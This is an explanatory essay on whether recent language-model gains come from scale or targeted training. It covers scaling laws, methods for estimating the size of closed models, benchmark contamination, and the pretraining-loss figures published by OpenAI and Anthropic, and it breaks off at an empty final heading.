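# Scale or targeted training: where recent gains in language models come from, and what benchmark trends can show

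## What is being asked, and the terms needed

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers compare these models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The tasks include solving competition mathematics problems, fixing bugs in real software, and answering science exam questions. Scores have risen quickly since 2022. Many benchmarks are now saturated, meaning the best models score so high that the results no longer distinguish between them.

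People who accept these scores still disagree about what produced them. One account credits scale, meaning larger models trained with more data and computing power. Another holds that the largest models stopped growing after 2023 and that the gains since then come mainly from targeted training, meaning training for particular kinds of task, often those that appear in tests. The two accounts lead to different expectations about untested tasks.

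### How a model is made

Training begins with pretraining. The developer sets the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it, whose count is the model's size) to random values and feeds the model a very large body of text. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the true next token more probable. After trillions of these predictions, the result is a base model. It contains a great deal of knowledge but makes a poor assistant because it only continues text. For example, it may respond to a question with a list of further questions.

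In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI chief scientist Pachocki (2026) describes pretraining as building a compressor, because a program that predicts text well can also store it in fewer bits. He sees the many other techniques in modern AI as mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that pretraining produces.

Post-training is all the training that comes after pretraining. It includes fine-tuning, in which the model practises the same prediction exercise on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to questions. The other main part is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring rule grades the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. In mathematics and programming, a computer can grade the attempts by comparing a final answer with the known one or by running a program against tests. Post-training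 also shapes the model's conduct. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, lists being a helpful, honest and harmless assistant among the things that RL teaches, along with solving science problems and writing code.

Models also use computing when they answer. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of working before it replies, and a longer chain usually makes a correct reply more likely. A 2026 interview with an OpenAI researcher, *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, discusses this tradeoff in GPT-5.5, whose Pro version uses more computing than the Thinking version and answers more slowly but is more often right. A model usually also runs inside a harness, which is the software that lets it search, run code or keep notes.

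How much credit each stage deserves depends partly on what post-training does. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) offers a simple division in which pretraining gives the model knowledge, post-training lets it access that knowledge, and the harness lets it apply it. If so, a jump in scores after RL draws on ability that was already latent in the base model. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, puts more weight on what RL adds. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, he describes models developing problem-solving strategies during RL, such as breaking a problem into intermediate calculations. Both descriptions can be partly right, and under either one the stages' contributions do not simply add up, because RL needs some successful attempts to reinforce. The same RL programme may therefore help a strong base model a great deal and a weak one very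 little.

### What "scale" can mean

Writers use the word for at least five quantities, which need not grow together.

| Quantity | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Parameters | The adjustable numbers in the model |
| Data | The tokens of text in pretraining |
| Pretraining compute | The arithmetic operations that pretraining takes |
| RL compute | The operations spent on practice attempts, on grading them and on adjusting the model |
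| Answering compute | The operations spent each time the finished model responds |

Training compute, without further qualification, means the total for all stages of training and leaves out answering.

A rule of thumb links parameters, data and pretraining compute:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Training compute is approximately C ≈ 6ND, where C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For each token, each parameter is used in about two operations when the model makes its prediction and about four more when the training procedure works out how to adjust the parameters. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, so for them N counts only the parameters in use. Meta's first Llama model with 7 billion parameters was trained on about 1 trillion tokens, while its Llama 3 model with 8 billion was trained on about 15 trillion.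 By this formula, compute rose about 17-fold while the number of parameters rose by only a seventh. Evidence that models have stopped getting larger therefore does not show that training compute has stopped increasing.

RL makes the word "scale" even harder to use. In his summary of 2025, Karpathy wrote that models stayed at roughly the same size while RL runs became much longer, because RL gave more capability per dollar and developers moved computing to it that they had meant for pretraining. In OpenAI's charts for its reasoning models o1 and o3, the score on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from about 26% to about 88% as RL compute increased roughly 10,000-fold. That gain came from scale, but it also came from targeted training, because the computing went into practice at reasoning problems, and competition mathematics is a standard example of a task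 that a computer can grade. The two explanations overlap here, so we could not separate them by finding out how much computing a developer used.

Evidence of transfer, meaning improvement on tasks that the training did not target, would help to choose between scale and targeted training as explanations. To a forecaster, a very large RL programme with wide transfer would look much like the older kind of scaling. Without transfer, it would look like many separate training efforts, each improving only the tasks it targeted.

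### Targeted training as a range

In contamination, the narrowest case, the benchmark's own questions or answers enter the training data, and the model can then reproduce an answer that it could not have worked out. This can happen by accident. A Google DeepMind employee, commenting on *Are the AI labs just cheating?*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, wrote that the company has several defences against such leaks but cannot promise to catch them all, because papers and blog posts sometimes reproduce benchmark items without marking them. The employee acknowledged having an interest in the matter, but the problem described could affect even a careful developer.

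Training on the test task means training a model on material that resembles a benchmark's questions but does not include them. A developer can do this deliberately, with practice questions in the same format. A developer can also do it indirectly, by trying several mixtures of pretraining data and keeping the one that gives the best benchmark results, which makes pretraining partly targeted at the benchmark. Testing a model on fresh questions of the same kind will expose contamination, because memorised answers do not fit them, but it will not expose training on the test task, which prepares the model for fresh questions too. The model's skill is real in that case, but it is unclear how far it extends beyond the benchmark's format.

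RL on similar tasks goes a step further, and benchmarks make it easier because they come with a scoring rule, which is most of what RL needs. Karpathy made this point in *2025 LLM Year in Review*, published in December 2025, when explaining why he had lost trust in benchmarks. He wrote that teams inside the AI companies inevitably build practice environments similar to benchmark tasks, and that models develop narrow peaks of ability that cover those tasks. He called training on the test set "a new art form", but the practice he described uses similar tasks and does not require the test questions themselves.

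At the broad end, a developer applies RL to very many kinds of task at once. The Dubois interview describes RL moving into real-world work in 2026, and away from rewards that a computer can verify towards what users find useful. Such broad training might produce general habits, such as planning, checking one's own work and recovering from mistakes, which would then help with tasks outside the training. Or it might only improve the kinds of task it includes, so that each new kind would still need its own training. Scores across a broad set of benchmarks would rise either way. To tell these possibilities apart, the developer needs a held-out task, which is kept out of training and used only for testing. An outside tester needs a secret task, whose kind is also undisclosed, so that developers cannot prepare for it.

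### Two measures: pretraining loss and the ECI

Pretraining loss describes the base model alone. It is the average negative log probability that the base model gives to the true next token in text it has not seen, and some writers call it log-perplexity. For a text of n tokens,

L = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

where each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better.

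Raschka uses the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has seen "I" and gives "really" a probability of 0.1, then "like" 0.5 and "chocolate" 0.2. The negative logarithms are 2.30, 0.69 and 1.61, and their average, the loss, is about 1.54. Reversing the logarithm gives e^(−1.54), or about 0.21. This is the geometric mean of the three probabilities, and it serves as the typical probability the model gave to the right token.

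Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported that OpenAI's loss figures fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, its 2022 model, to under 0.8 for its newest models. A loss of 0.99 means a typical probability of about 0.37 for the right token, and a loss of 0.76 means about 0.47. This difference compounds over a passage, so a drop of 0.23 in the loss makes an exact 100-token passage about ten billion times more probable.

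This measure is useful here because, as Kaplan notes, it does not depend on the RL stage, so a developer cannot lower it by adding RL to a finished base model. But its value depends on the text, which Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, describe in OpenAI's case as a fixed held-out set from the company's own code. It also depends on how a developer splits text into tokens, which makes figures from different model families hard to compare, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Loss also does not measure success at any task. Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which has an infinite loss but could be arbitrarily capable.

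For finished models, the usual summary is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research group Epoch AI estimates from a model's results on many benchmarks. It uses the approach of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which fits the observed results by estimating a capability for each model, and a difficulty and a slope (how quickly scores rise with capability) for each benchmark. The scale is arbitrary, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. A highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its own field.

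The ECI reflects the combined effect of every stage of training, so a rise in it does not show which stage was responsible. Any effect of targeted training on the underlying benchmark scores also carries over to the ECI. Whether one number can represent so many different tests depends on how closely their scores move together, which is an empirical question.

### How the claim arose

The turn towards RL began before outsiders heard of any trouble with pretraining. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki writes that OpenAI became confident it could scale up the training of reasoning models when an internal project produced its first results in mid-2023.

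The public version of the claim dates from late 2024, when The Information, Bloomberg and Reuters reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were getting diminishing returns from their next, larger models. Tech Brew's *Top AI models may have hit a wall* (2024) listed the reasons being given at the time: developers had nearly run out of human-written text, costs were rising faster than results, and energy shortages had set training back. Sophie Lebrecht, chief operating officer of the Allen Institute for AI, told the outlet that she saw "a sort of saturated performance at the pre-training level" but plenty of room for improvement in post-training. She expected developers to work on particular fields and uses from then on.

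Sceptics drew a stronger conclusion. *A Bear Case*, a set of predictions posted online before GPT-5's release, said that larger models would bring "meaningless benchmark jumps" and that RL would not generalise meaningfully beyond domains where answers are easy to verify. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and disappointed many users, the computer scientist and writer Cal Newport brought the argument to a wide audience in The New Yorker and in a companion essay, *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* (2025). He compared pretraining to building a car and post-training to souping it up. He described GPT-3 and GPT-4 as better cars and later models as tuned versions of existing ones, with improvements "much more focused than before". He expected products to keep improving in small steps, without further large leaps in ability.

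Newport's essay combines three claims that need separate evidence: that developers found pretraining disappointing, that post-training supplied nearly all the progress of 2025, and that the resulting gains were narrow. The first two could be true even if the gains were general. Newport's evidence for narrowness was thin. It consisted of the early reception of one product and a remark by the AI critic Gary Marcus that he did not hear many companies calling the 2025 models a lot more useful than those of 2024. The reports about pretraining can also be read in more than one way. Karpathy's explanation is that RL offered better value, which would have led developers to move their computing to it even if larger models had kept improving at the old rate.

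The forecast has held up poorly. According to Stanciuc, by November 2026 OpenAI's models had reached expert level in cybersecurity and were producing results on open problems in mathematics, and the company's pretraining loss was lower than ever. So large leaps did come, but it is still unclear how general they are, because a computer can check the work in mathematics and much of cybersecurity.

### What a forecaster has at stake

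Suppose that a model's score on some kind of task rises in a year by g + e, where g is an improvement shared by all tasks of similar difficulty and e comes from training on that kind of task in particular. A forecaster looking at a benchmark sees only the sum. If the score rose by 30 points and g was 25, then a comparable task that no one tested or trained for should also have risen by about 25 points. If g was 5, it rose by about 5. The benchmark's trend line is identical in the two cases. (Real tasks do not divide so neatly, since training on one kind may help close neighbours and leave distant tasks untouched.)

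If g is large, a benchmark trend is evidence about work that no benchmark covers. If it is small, a forecast for an untested task has to rest instead on whether a developer will want to train for the task, whether suitable training material exists, and whether anyone can grade the attempts cheaply. *Large language models are general but not that general*, an essay from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, leans towards a small g. It grants that pretraining on the public web made models far more general than earlier software, but argues that progress became harder once developers had used up that text, and that doing well on a specific task now takes work directed at it. Its examples of what pretraining alone doesn't achieve are ordinary tasks, such as writing in a style that many editors could adopt or using a simple website reliably.

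Even if the essay is right, benchmark trends are still somewhat useful for forecasting performance on commercially important tasks. Developers have reason to train models for those tasks, and past trends give some idea of how fast scores rise once they try. The trends are least useful for tasks that developers have overlooked, or for which good performance takes months to recognise.

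## What is known about the size and training compute of the largest models

The claim that the largest models stopped growing after 2023 began with a break in a steep trend. OpenAI's GPT-1 had 117 million parameters, and GPT-3 had 175 billion two years later. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had about 1.8 trillion by the usual outside estimate. In *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, a newsletter for Epoch AI, Erdil (2024) calculated that the same pace would have produced models of nearly 10 trillion parameters by the end of 2024. He concluded that the leading models at that time were probably about a tenth the size of GPT-4.

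OpenAI and Anthropic did not publish the sizes of these models, so Erdil had to infer them, partly from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and count. The two best at the time, Mistral Large 2 and Llama 3.3, had 123 billion and 70 billion parameters and outperformed the original GPT-4 across a broad set of benchmarks. This showed that a model no longer needed GPT-4's size to match its scores, but not that OpenAI and Anthropic had actually moved to smaller models. To assess that, Erdil used speed and price.

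### Inferring a secret model's size from speed and price

To produce each token, the chips running a model must read the parameters it uses from memory. Memory delivers data at a fixed rate, so a model that uses fewer parameters can run faster. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group of chips reads 20 trillion bytes a second and that each parameter takes up one byte. A model that uses 400 billion parameters per token can give a user at most 50 tokens a second, while one that uses 100 billion can give up to 200. The second model also needs fewer operations per token, so the same chips can serve more customers and the company can charge less.

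Operators can cut costs by batching, in which the chips read the parameters once and apply them to many customers' requests together. A larger batch lowers the cost per request but slows every reply. Speed or price alone is therefore weak evidence of a model's size, because a company can improve one at the expense of the other. Making a very large model both fast and cheap is much harder.

In late 2024 OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens a second and charged $10 per million output tokens. Its predecessor GPT-4 Turbo ran at no more than about 55 tokens a second and cost $30, and the original GPT-4 cost $60. Erdil used an Epoch AI model of serving costs to estimate the speed and cost of running GPT-4 and scaled-down versions of it on Nvidia's H200 chips at $3 per chip-hour. GPT-4o's speed and price fit the estimates for a model about an eighth of GPT-4's size, or around 200 billion parameters.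 He thought this estimate could easily be off by a factor of two, but even then GPT-4o would be much smaller than GPT-4.

Erdil's figure for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about 400 billion parameters, is less certain. Sonnet ran at about 60 tokens a second and cost $15 per million output tokens. Erdil conceded that a very well-optimised provider selling at cost might have served GPT-4 itself at that speed and price. His lower estimate for Sonnet depends on the assumption that Anthropic was charging well above cost.

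In 2024, the newsletter AI Snake Oil used price alone as a rough proxy and found the same pattern at three developers. GPT-4o cost a quarter as much as GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a fifth as much as Claude 3 Opus, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro was cheaper than Gemini 1.0 Ultra. In each pair, the newer model was at least as capable.

Outsiders who estimate a model's size from its price have to guess the company's profit margin, the chips it uses, its batch sizes and how many bytes it stores per parameter. Their estimates can be badly wrong, because the same model can sell at different prices. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists one model at $40 per million output tokens normally and $80 in a fast mode that produces tokens up to 2.5 times faster. Google launched Gemini 4 Argon at half price, and according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026),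 the cost of an average task in its test suite will rise from $1.99 to $3.98 when the promotion ends, with no change in the model. The cost of a task also depends on how many tokens the model writes as well as on its size, and Argon wrote 62,000 tokens per task while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote 27,000.

### Why a developer would shrink a model

Before 2023, developers mostly chose a model's size to get the best result from a given training budget. After ChatGPT and GPT-4 brought in far more users than they had planned for, the cost of running a model began to matter as much as the cost of training it. Erdil considers this surge in demand a major reason for the shrinkage. AI Snake Oil adds that cost was preventing many possible products from being built, especially agents that call a model tens or hundreds of times to finish one task. Reasoning models strengthened the incentive to make models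 smaller, because a model that writes ten tokens of working for every token the user sees has to generate text much faster than a person reads to keep up with the user.

Developers can keep a smaller model capable by training it on more text, and a scaling law shows what this costs. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann and colleagues, who in 2022 trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens. It has the form

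L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where L is the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, since no model can predict text perfectly. The second term is the penalty for having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the penalty for limited data. Researchers call this the Chinchilla law, after the 70-billion-parameter model that Hoffmann's team trained to test it.

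The published coefficients were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from a chart and found that the fitted curve missed them. The paper had rounded its coefficients too coarsely, and the fitting program had stopped before it reached the best answer. Their corrected version is

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

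On this fit, training on about 20 tokens per parameter, as Chinchilla did, minimizes training compute for a given loss. The first row below is Chinchilla, and the other two are smaller models with the same predicted loss. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (the 6ND rule), and serving takes about two.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Loss | Training compute | Operations per token served |
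|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 | 5.9 × 10²³ | 140 billion |
| 35 billion | 3.65 trillion | 0.104 | 0.053 | 1.974 | 7.7 × 10²³ | 70 billion |
| 17.5 billion | 29 trillion | 0.132 | 0.025 | 1.974 | 3.1 × 10²⁴ | 35 billion |

Halving the model's size requires about 30% more training compute and halves the compute needed to generate each token. The extra training takes about 1.8 × 10²³ operations, and the smaller model saves 70 billion operations per token, so the savings offset the extra training after about 2.5 trillion tokens. A service that generates 100 billion tokens a day would reach that total in less than a month.

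The second halving is much less favorable, because it multiplies the text required by eight and brings training compute to more than five times the original amount. Below about 11 billion parameters, the size penalty alone keeps the loss above the original level, however much data is used. A developer can therefore shrink a model considerably at a given level of quality by adding data, but can't keep doing so by that means alone.

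These figures extrapolate well beyond the models behind the formula, and they are sensitive to the coefficients. With the uncorrected coefficients, the 35-billion-parameter model would need only about 2.6 trillion tokens and slightly less training compute than the 70-billion one. The broad recommendation is more robust than the exact numbers. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, deliberately distorted the parameter counts in the original data and found that the main results held up even with sizable errors. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different formula, which on one full set of training runs predicted the loss of larger models with about a third of the Chinchilla formula's error.

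Developers can also shrink a model through distillation, in which they train a small model to imitate a larger one, for example on text that the larger one has written. Erdil thinks both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were probably made this way. If so, their parameter counts understate the role of scale, because some of their ability comes from the compute used to train the larger models. Part of the shrinkage was also a one-time correction. A 2020 scaling law had recommended far more parameters per training token, and developers who switched to the Chinchilla ratio built smaller models for the same compute.

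### Total and active parameters

The "size" of a mixture-of-experts model can mean its total or its active parameter count. Such a model contains many parallel blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small component picks a few of them for each token. The total count includes every expert, while the active count includes only the parameters used for a given token. A model with a trillion total parameters might use 40 billion per token. It would be more than twice as large as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token, but would do about a tenth of the arithmetic per token.

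The 6ND rule uses the active parameter count, but a model's speed and price depend on both the active and total counts. In a large batch, different tokens go to different experts, so the chips read most of the model. This makes the estimate for GPT-4o more uncertain. Erdil compared GPT-4o with scaled-down copies of GPT-4, so if OpenAI also reduced the share of parameters used for each token, the true total could be higher than 200 billion.

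Total parameters seem to matter more for knowledge than active parameters. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) compared both counts with the number of obscure facts that mixture-of-experts models could recall. The total count explained 67% of the variation between models, while the active count explained 41%. A developer can therefore add knowledge by adding experts, without a proportional increase in computation per token.

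### Sizes and compute up to late 2026

OpenAI described GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, as its largest model yet, which contradicts the literal claim that model sizes peaked with GPT-4. OpenAI charged $150 per million output tokens for it, two and a half times the original GPT-4 price. But a larger model does not necessarily make effective use of its extra compute. The investment firm Bridgewater judged Google's Gemini 3, from November 2025, to be the first released model to make effective use of significantly more pretraining compute than GPT-4o. This judgment deserves caution because no developer has disclosed the training runs involved. If it is right, effective pretraining scale grew little for about a year and a half, roughly the period when the reports of diminishing returns appeared.

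For 2026, the size of a closed model can also be estimated without using prices. Li observes that a model has to store arbitrary facts, such as the year a minor museum opened, because it can't work them out. Earlier experiments suggest that models store roughly two to four bits of such knowledge per parameter. Li wrote 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity and tested 93 open-weight models with known sizes, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. The share of correct answers rose steadily with the logarithm of the parameter count, so a closed model's score can be used to estimate its size.

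These estimates are coarse, with a 90% interval that extends about threefold in either direction, wider than the error usually quoted for the price method. They also understate the size of models that refuse to answer questions about people. The method's advantage is that its errors don't depend on discounts or profit margins. By Li's April 2026 estimates, several closed models were plausibly larger than the largest open-weight model, which had 1.6 trillion parameters. That would make them at least about as large as GPT-4, and well above the 200 to 400 billion parameters Erdil estimated for the leading models of 2024.

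Open-weight models have grown too, and their parameter counts are public. The best one in Erdil's comparison had 123 billion parameters, while Mistral's Large 4, whose weights the company released in October 2026, had a trillion, according to The Next Web. Some of this growth may reflect a move from dense models, which use every parameter for every token, to mixtures of experts, which use only some of them. The total parameter count could therefore rise eightfold without any increase in the number used for each token.

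Li cites an estimate that the capability of models of a given size, as measured by standard benchmarks, doubles about every three and a half months, and that a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 matches a 70-billion-parameter one from 2023. But across 100 open-weight models with known release dates, Li found that newer models recalled no more obscure facts than older ones of the same size, within the margin of error. Li concludes that reasoning can be compressed into fewer parameters but facts cannot. This is plausible, but targeted training could produce the same pattern, because developers have good reason to train small models on material resembling standard benchmarks and little reason to train them on the founding dates of obscure museums.

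Training compute kept growing even while the leading models got smaller, as the Llama models show. AI Snake Oil, though sceptical about scaling in general, expected this in 2024. Some of the later growth went into RL. The capability measures in Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* rose faster around the time that RL spread and answers got longer. Firm numbers for 2026 are scarce. *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who speculated, based on Anthropic's overall supply of computing, that the company trained Claude Mythos Preview with about 10²⁷ operations. That is about 1,700 times the compute of the 70-billion-parameter model in the table, and roughly in line with Epoch AI's long-run trend for leading models.

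Even an accurate compute figure would not be enough to determine the model's size. If Anthropic had used all 10²⁷ operations for pretraining, the model would have about 2.9 trillion active parameters at 20 tokens per parameter, or about 900 billion at 200 tokens per parameter. Both numbers would be lower if some of the compute went into RL.

### Comparing models from the same developer

Comparing models from different companies mixes up the effect of size with the effects of data, methods and staff. Two models that one company releases at about the same time are likely to differ less in those other respects. Anthropic released such a pair in spring 2026, first Claude Mythos Preview and then Claude Opus 4.7. Using its internal version of the ECI, the company fitted a straight line to the scores of its eight leading models up to Claude Opus 4.6. The line rises by 13.6 points a year. Mythos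 Preview scored about 5.8 points above it, equivalent to about five months of progress at that rate. Opus 4.7 scored only about 1.0 point above the line, which is within the error bars.

If a better training method had lifted all of Anthropic's models that spring, Opus 4.7 should have improved too. So whatever improved Mythos was probably specific to it, or at least had not reached Opus yet. Size is an obvious candidate. According to *Over eight months of progress in two*, leaked information indicated that Mythos Preview belonged to a new tier of Anthropic models, above Opus. Commentators also noted that it cost about five times as much as Opus and inferred that it was about five times larger. However, prices for this tier have been a poor guide to size. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) gives a price of $50 per million output tokens for the June upgrade, and the November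 upgrade cost $40, but that drop does not imply that the model had a fifth fewer parameters.

It's reasonable to believe that Mythos is larger than Opus, but not to say by how much, because Anthropic has not published a parameter count. It is even harder to say how much of the 5.8-point gain came from size, because a company building its most expensive model would normally also give it more data, more RL and more attention from its researchers. Greenblatt expected the gain to come substantially from larger or better pretraining, and "better" could include better data or methods with no increase in size.

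Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, raises the possibility that Anthropic made an unusually large increase in training compute for Mythos that it could not sustain. The model's lead would then be progress brought forward from later releases. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, later examined a longer run of Anthropic's scores and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration it saw. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong post that replots METR's chart, still finds a jump at Mythos hard to dismiss. One suggestion there is that Mythos had the compute expected from the trend, while Opus 4.7 and 4.8 had much less. If so, compute would still explain the gap between Mythos and the Opus models, without any unusual increase for Mythos.

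The gap did not last. dprkay observes that Opus 5.5, a later model from the originally smaller tier, scored close to the Mythos trend line, and suggests that Anthropic had distilled some of Mythos's ability into it. That would repeat the pattern Erdil suspected in 2024, in which a large model advances first and a cheaper one catches up through distillation.

Google's models also show gains from more than one source. On the Artificial Analysis index, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 30. The later Gemini 3.8 Flash, from Google's cheaper and presumably smaller line, scored about 41, and Gemini 4 Argon scored 53. Google therefore gained about 11 points while apparently moving to a smaller model, and about 12 more when it returned to a larger class. Size may account for some of the second gain but not the first, though Google has not disclosed the size of any of the three models.

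Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant overall acceleration of AI research and development. The company attributed Argon's above-trend score on its internal capability index to more compute and organisational investment, as Decrypt reported in October. This is unusually direct testimony in favour of scale, since Google can see its own records. But "compute" covers RL as well as pretraining, and the company did not say how it divided the increase. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, notes that Google's parent Alphabet announced its "most ambitious pre-training run yet" for Gemini 4 in July 2026, but it is unclear whether Argon came out of that run.

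A month later the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in an interview that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The term here means using AI systems to help build their successors. The two statements are compatible if AI help mattered for particular parts of the work without yet speeding up the whole, but they make it harder to treat compute as the only cause.

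### Which version of the claim holds

The leading models in general use became smaller between GPT-4's release and the end of 2024. Several developers replaced large models with cheaper, faster and equally capable ones, and the estimated reduction in size for GPT-4o is too large for known errors in the estimate to account for. "About ten times smaller" is a fair description of the change, though the exact factor is uncertain.

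The claim fits 2025 less well. OpenAI built a larger model, but the sizes of most of that year's leading models remain unknown. Erdil had given an 80% chance that most next-generation models would have more parameters than GPT-4, so nobody outside the companies can tell whether he was right. The claim is probably false for 2026, given Li's estimates and the new tier at Anthropic. It was wrong about training compute for the whole period.

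None of this shows whether recent gains came from scale or targeted training, because developers change other things whenever they change the size of a model. Gains without growth in size can still come from scale, if the smaller model had more training compute or learned from a larger one. Nor is a parameter count enough to explain a larger model's lead. Even if all of Mythos's 5.8-point lead came from its extra parameters, they might have made it better at everything, or they might have let it get more out of the same RL on coding and mathematics, the kinds of task that capability indices contain.

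## What the developers' pretraining-loss records show

A model's size and training compute do not show which stage of training improved it. Pretraining loss is more direct evidence because post-training cannot change it. If benchmark scores rise while the loss stays flat, most of the improvement probably came after pretraining. If the loss falls, the base model has become better at predicting the test text.

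AI companies rarely publish these figures. OpenAI published its own on 22 November 2026 and Anthropic on 4 December. Pachocki wrote that publishing them would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but that the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. He wants developers to agree on limits, based partly on loss, that they would not cross until they can better understand and monitor their models. Much of the commentary is therefore about whether loss is a good basis for limits, but the same arguments also bear on what loss can show about the causes of progress.

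### What can change the loss

A lower loss can come from a larger model, more text, methods that get more out of the same text and computing power, or a change in the mixture of text. A model pretrained on more code will predict code better, so its loss on a test set of code will fall even if it has improved little elsewhere. Raschka expects some future gains in pretraining to come from decisions about the mixture, such as how much code to include.

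The mixture also affects benchmark scores. In *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution* (2026), researchers pretrained models on different bodies of text and measured how closely each one's word frequencies matched those of the benchmarks. Models scored higher when the match was closer. Loss can therefore separate the effects of pretraining from the effects of what came later, but it can't separate general improvement from targeted improvement.

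A result on one kind of text also doesn't guarantee the same result on another. Developers usually reported one loss figure for a mixed collection of text, so *PALOMA* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) introduced a test that reports loss separately for many kinds. OpenAI's published record is limited to one kind of test text, code from a single company.

Details of the training procedure can also change the pretraining loss. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese-language account of Anthropic's post, lists several that Kaplan raised. For example, developers usually make smaller and smaller adjustments to the parameters towards the end of pretraining, which lowers the final loss. A developer who handles that phase differently may finish with a higher loss and still get an equally good model after RL. Kaplan worried that companies could use such choices to evade a limit,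 but the same choices could also make an honest comparison between two models less reliable.

### The published figures

OpenAI's record covers 13 models. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives the loss as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. The lowest loss, 0.732, is for an internal model that OpenAI had not released by November 2026.

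Cotra and Denain fitted two joined straight lines to this record for METR, leaving out the internal model. The loss falls by 0.022 a year before a break in February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after it, which is 7.1 times as fast. METR's range for this ratio is roughly four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish report on METR's work.

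One reason for caution about the ratio is that the loss fell unevenly during the slow period. It fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 in 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, then by less than 0.01 between GPT-4 and o3, which OpenAI released two years later. A single line through both intervals doesn't describe the rate in either one well.

The table lists some of the published losses alongside scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. All the figures come from 机器之心's account. "Claude 3.6 Sonnet" is the informal name for an update of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

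| Developer | Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| OpenAI | o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
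| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic | Internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Anthropic | Internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The two companies used different test text, so Anthropic's lower losses do not mean that its base models are better. The AECI scores are easier to compare, though Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one.

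Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, an average of about 0.020 a year. From then to the internal model of November 2026, it fell at about 0.043 a year, roughly twice as fast. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than in OpenAI's. The difference may be partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat in the earlier years, while Anthropic's was still falling.

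### Higher scores at an unchanged loss

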